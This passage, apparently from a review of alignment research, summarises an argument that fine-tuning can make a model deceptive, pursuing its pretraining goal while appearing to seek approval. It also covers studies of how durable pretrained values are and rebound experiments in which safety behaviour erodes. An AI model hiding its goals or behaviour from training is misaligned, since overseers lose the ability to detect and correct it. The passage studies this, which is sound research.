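The post also argues that fine-tuning could make a non-deceptive model deceptive. For example, a model pretrained to predict text already has a detailed understanding of human approval. If fine-tuning then rewards approval, it may be easier for the model to use that understanding to pursue its old goal than to adopt approval as a new one.

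The post says that both arguments apply only if pretraining produces a model with a goal related to the pretraining loss. A commenter objects that this is probably false of language models, which seem better described as bundles of heuristics that reproduce the distribution of human text. The commenter thinks the argument might apply to models pretrained with reinforcement learning, though even that is unclear. The post offers no experiments and says that pretraining could still be good for alignment overall.

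Small residuals can protect good values too. If a model is already honest and a customer fine-tunes it on honest answers about a company's products, little in that training would push it to be less honest. Durable early values are most plausible in this situation, which meets the condition in *Helpfulness Hurts* that later training should not compete with them. If elasticity comes from the volume of pretraining data, values that appear throughout that data should last longer than values added by a small dataset at the end. *Language Models Resist Alignment* recommends cleaning the pretraining data partly for this reason, but notes that this is expensive.

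The protection is weaker against an attacker who wants to remove the values, because training a model to comply with dangerous requests starts with large residuals. In the rebound experiments, which come closest to this situation, the larger models lost their safe behaviour sooner. The reversed experiment is more encouraging, because the larger models also moved away from an unwanted style faster when later training opposed it. That gives some reason to expect safety training to work on bad behaviour that shows during training, but not on behaviour that stays hidden.
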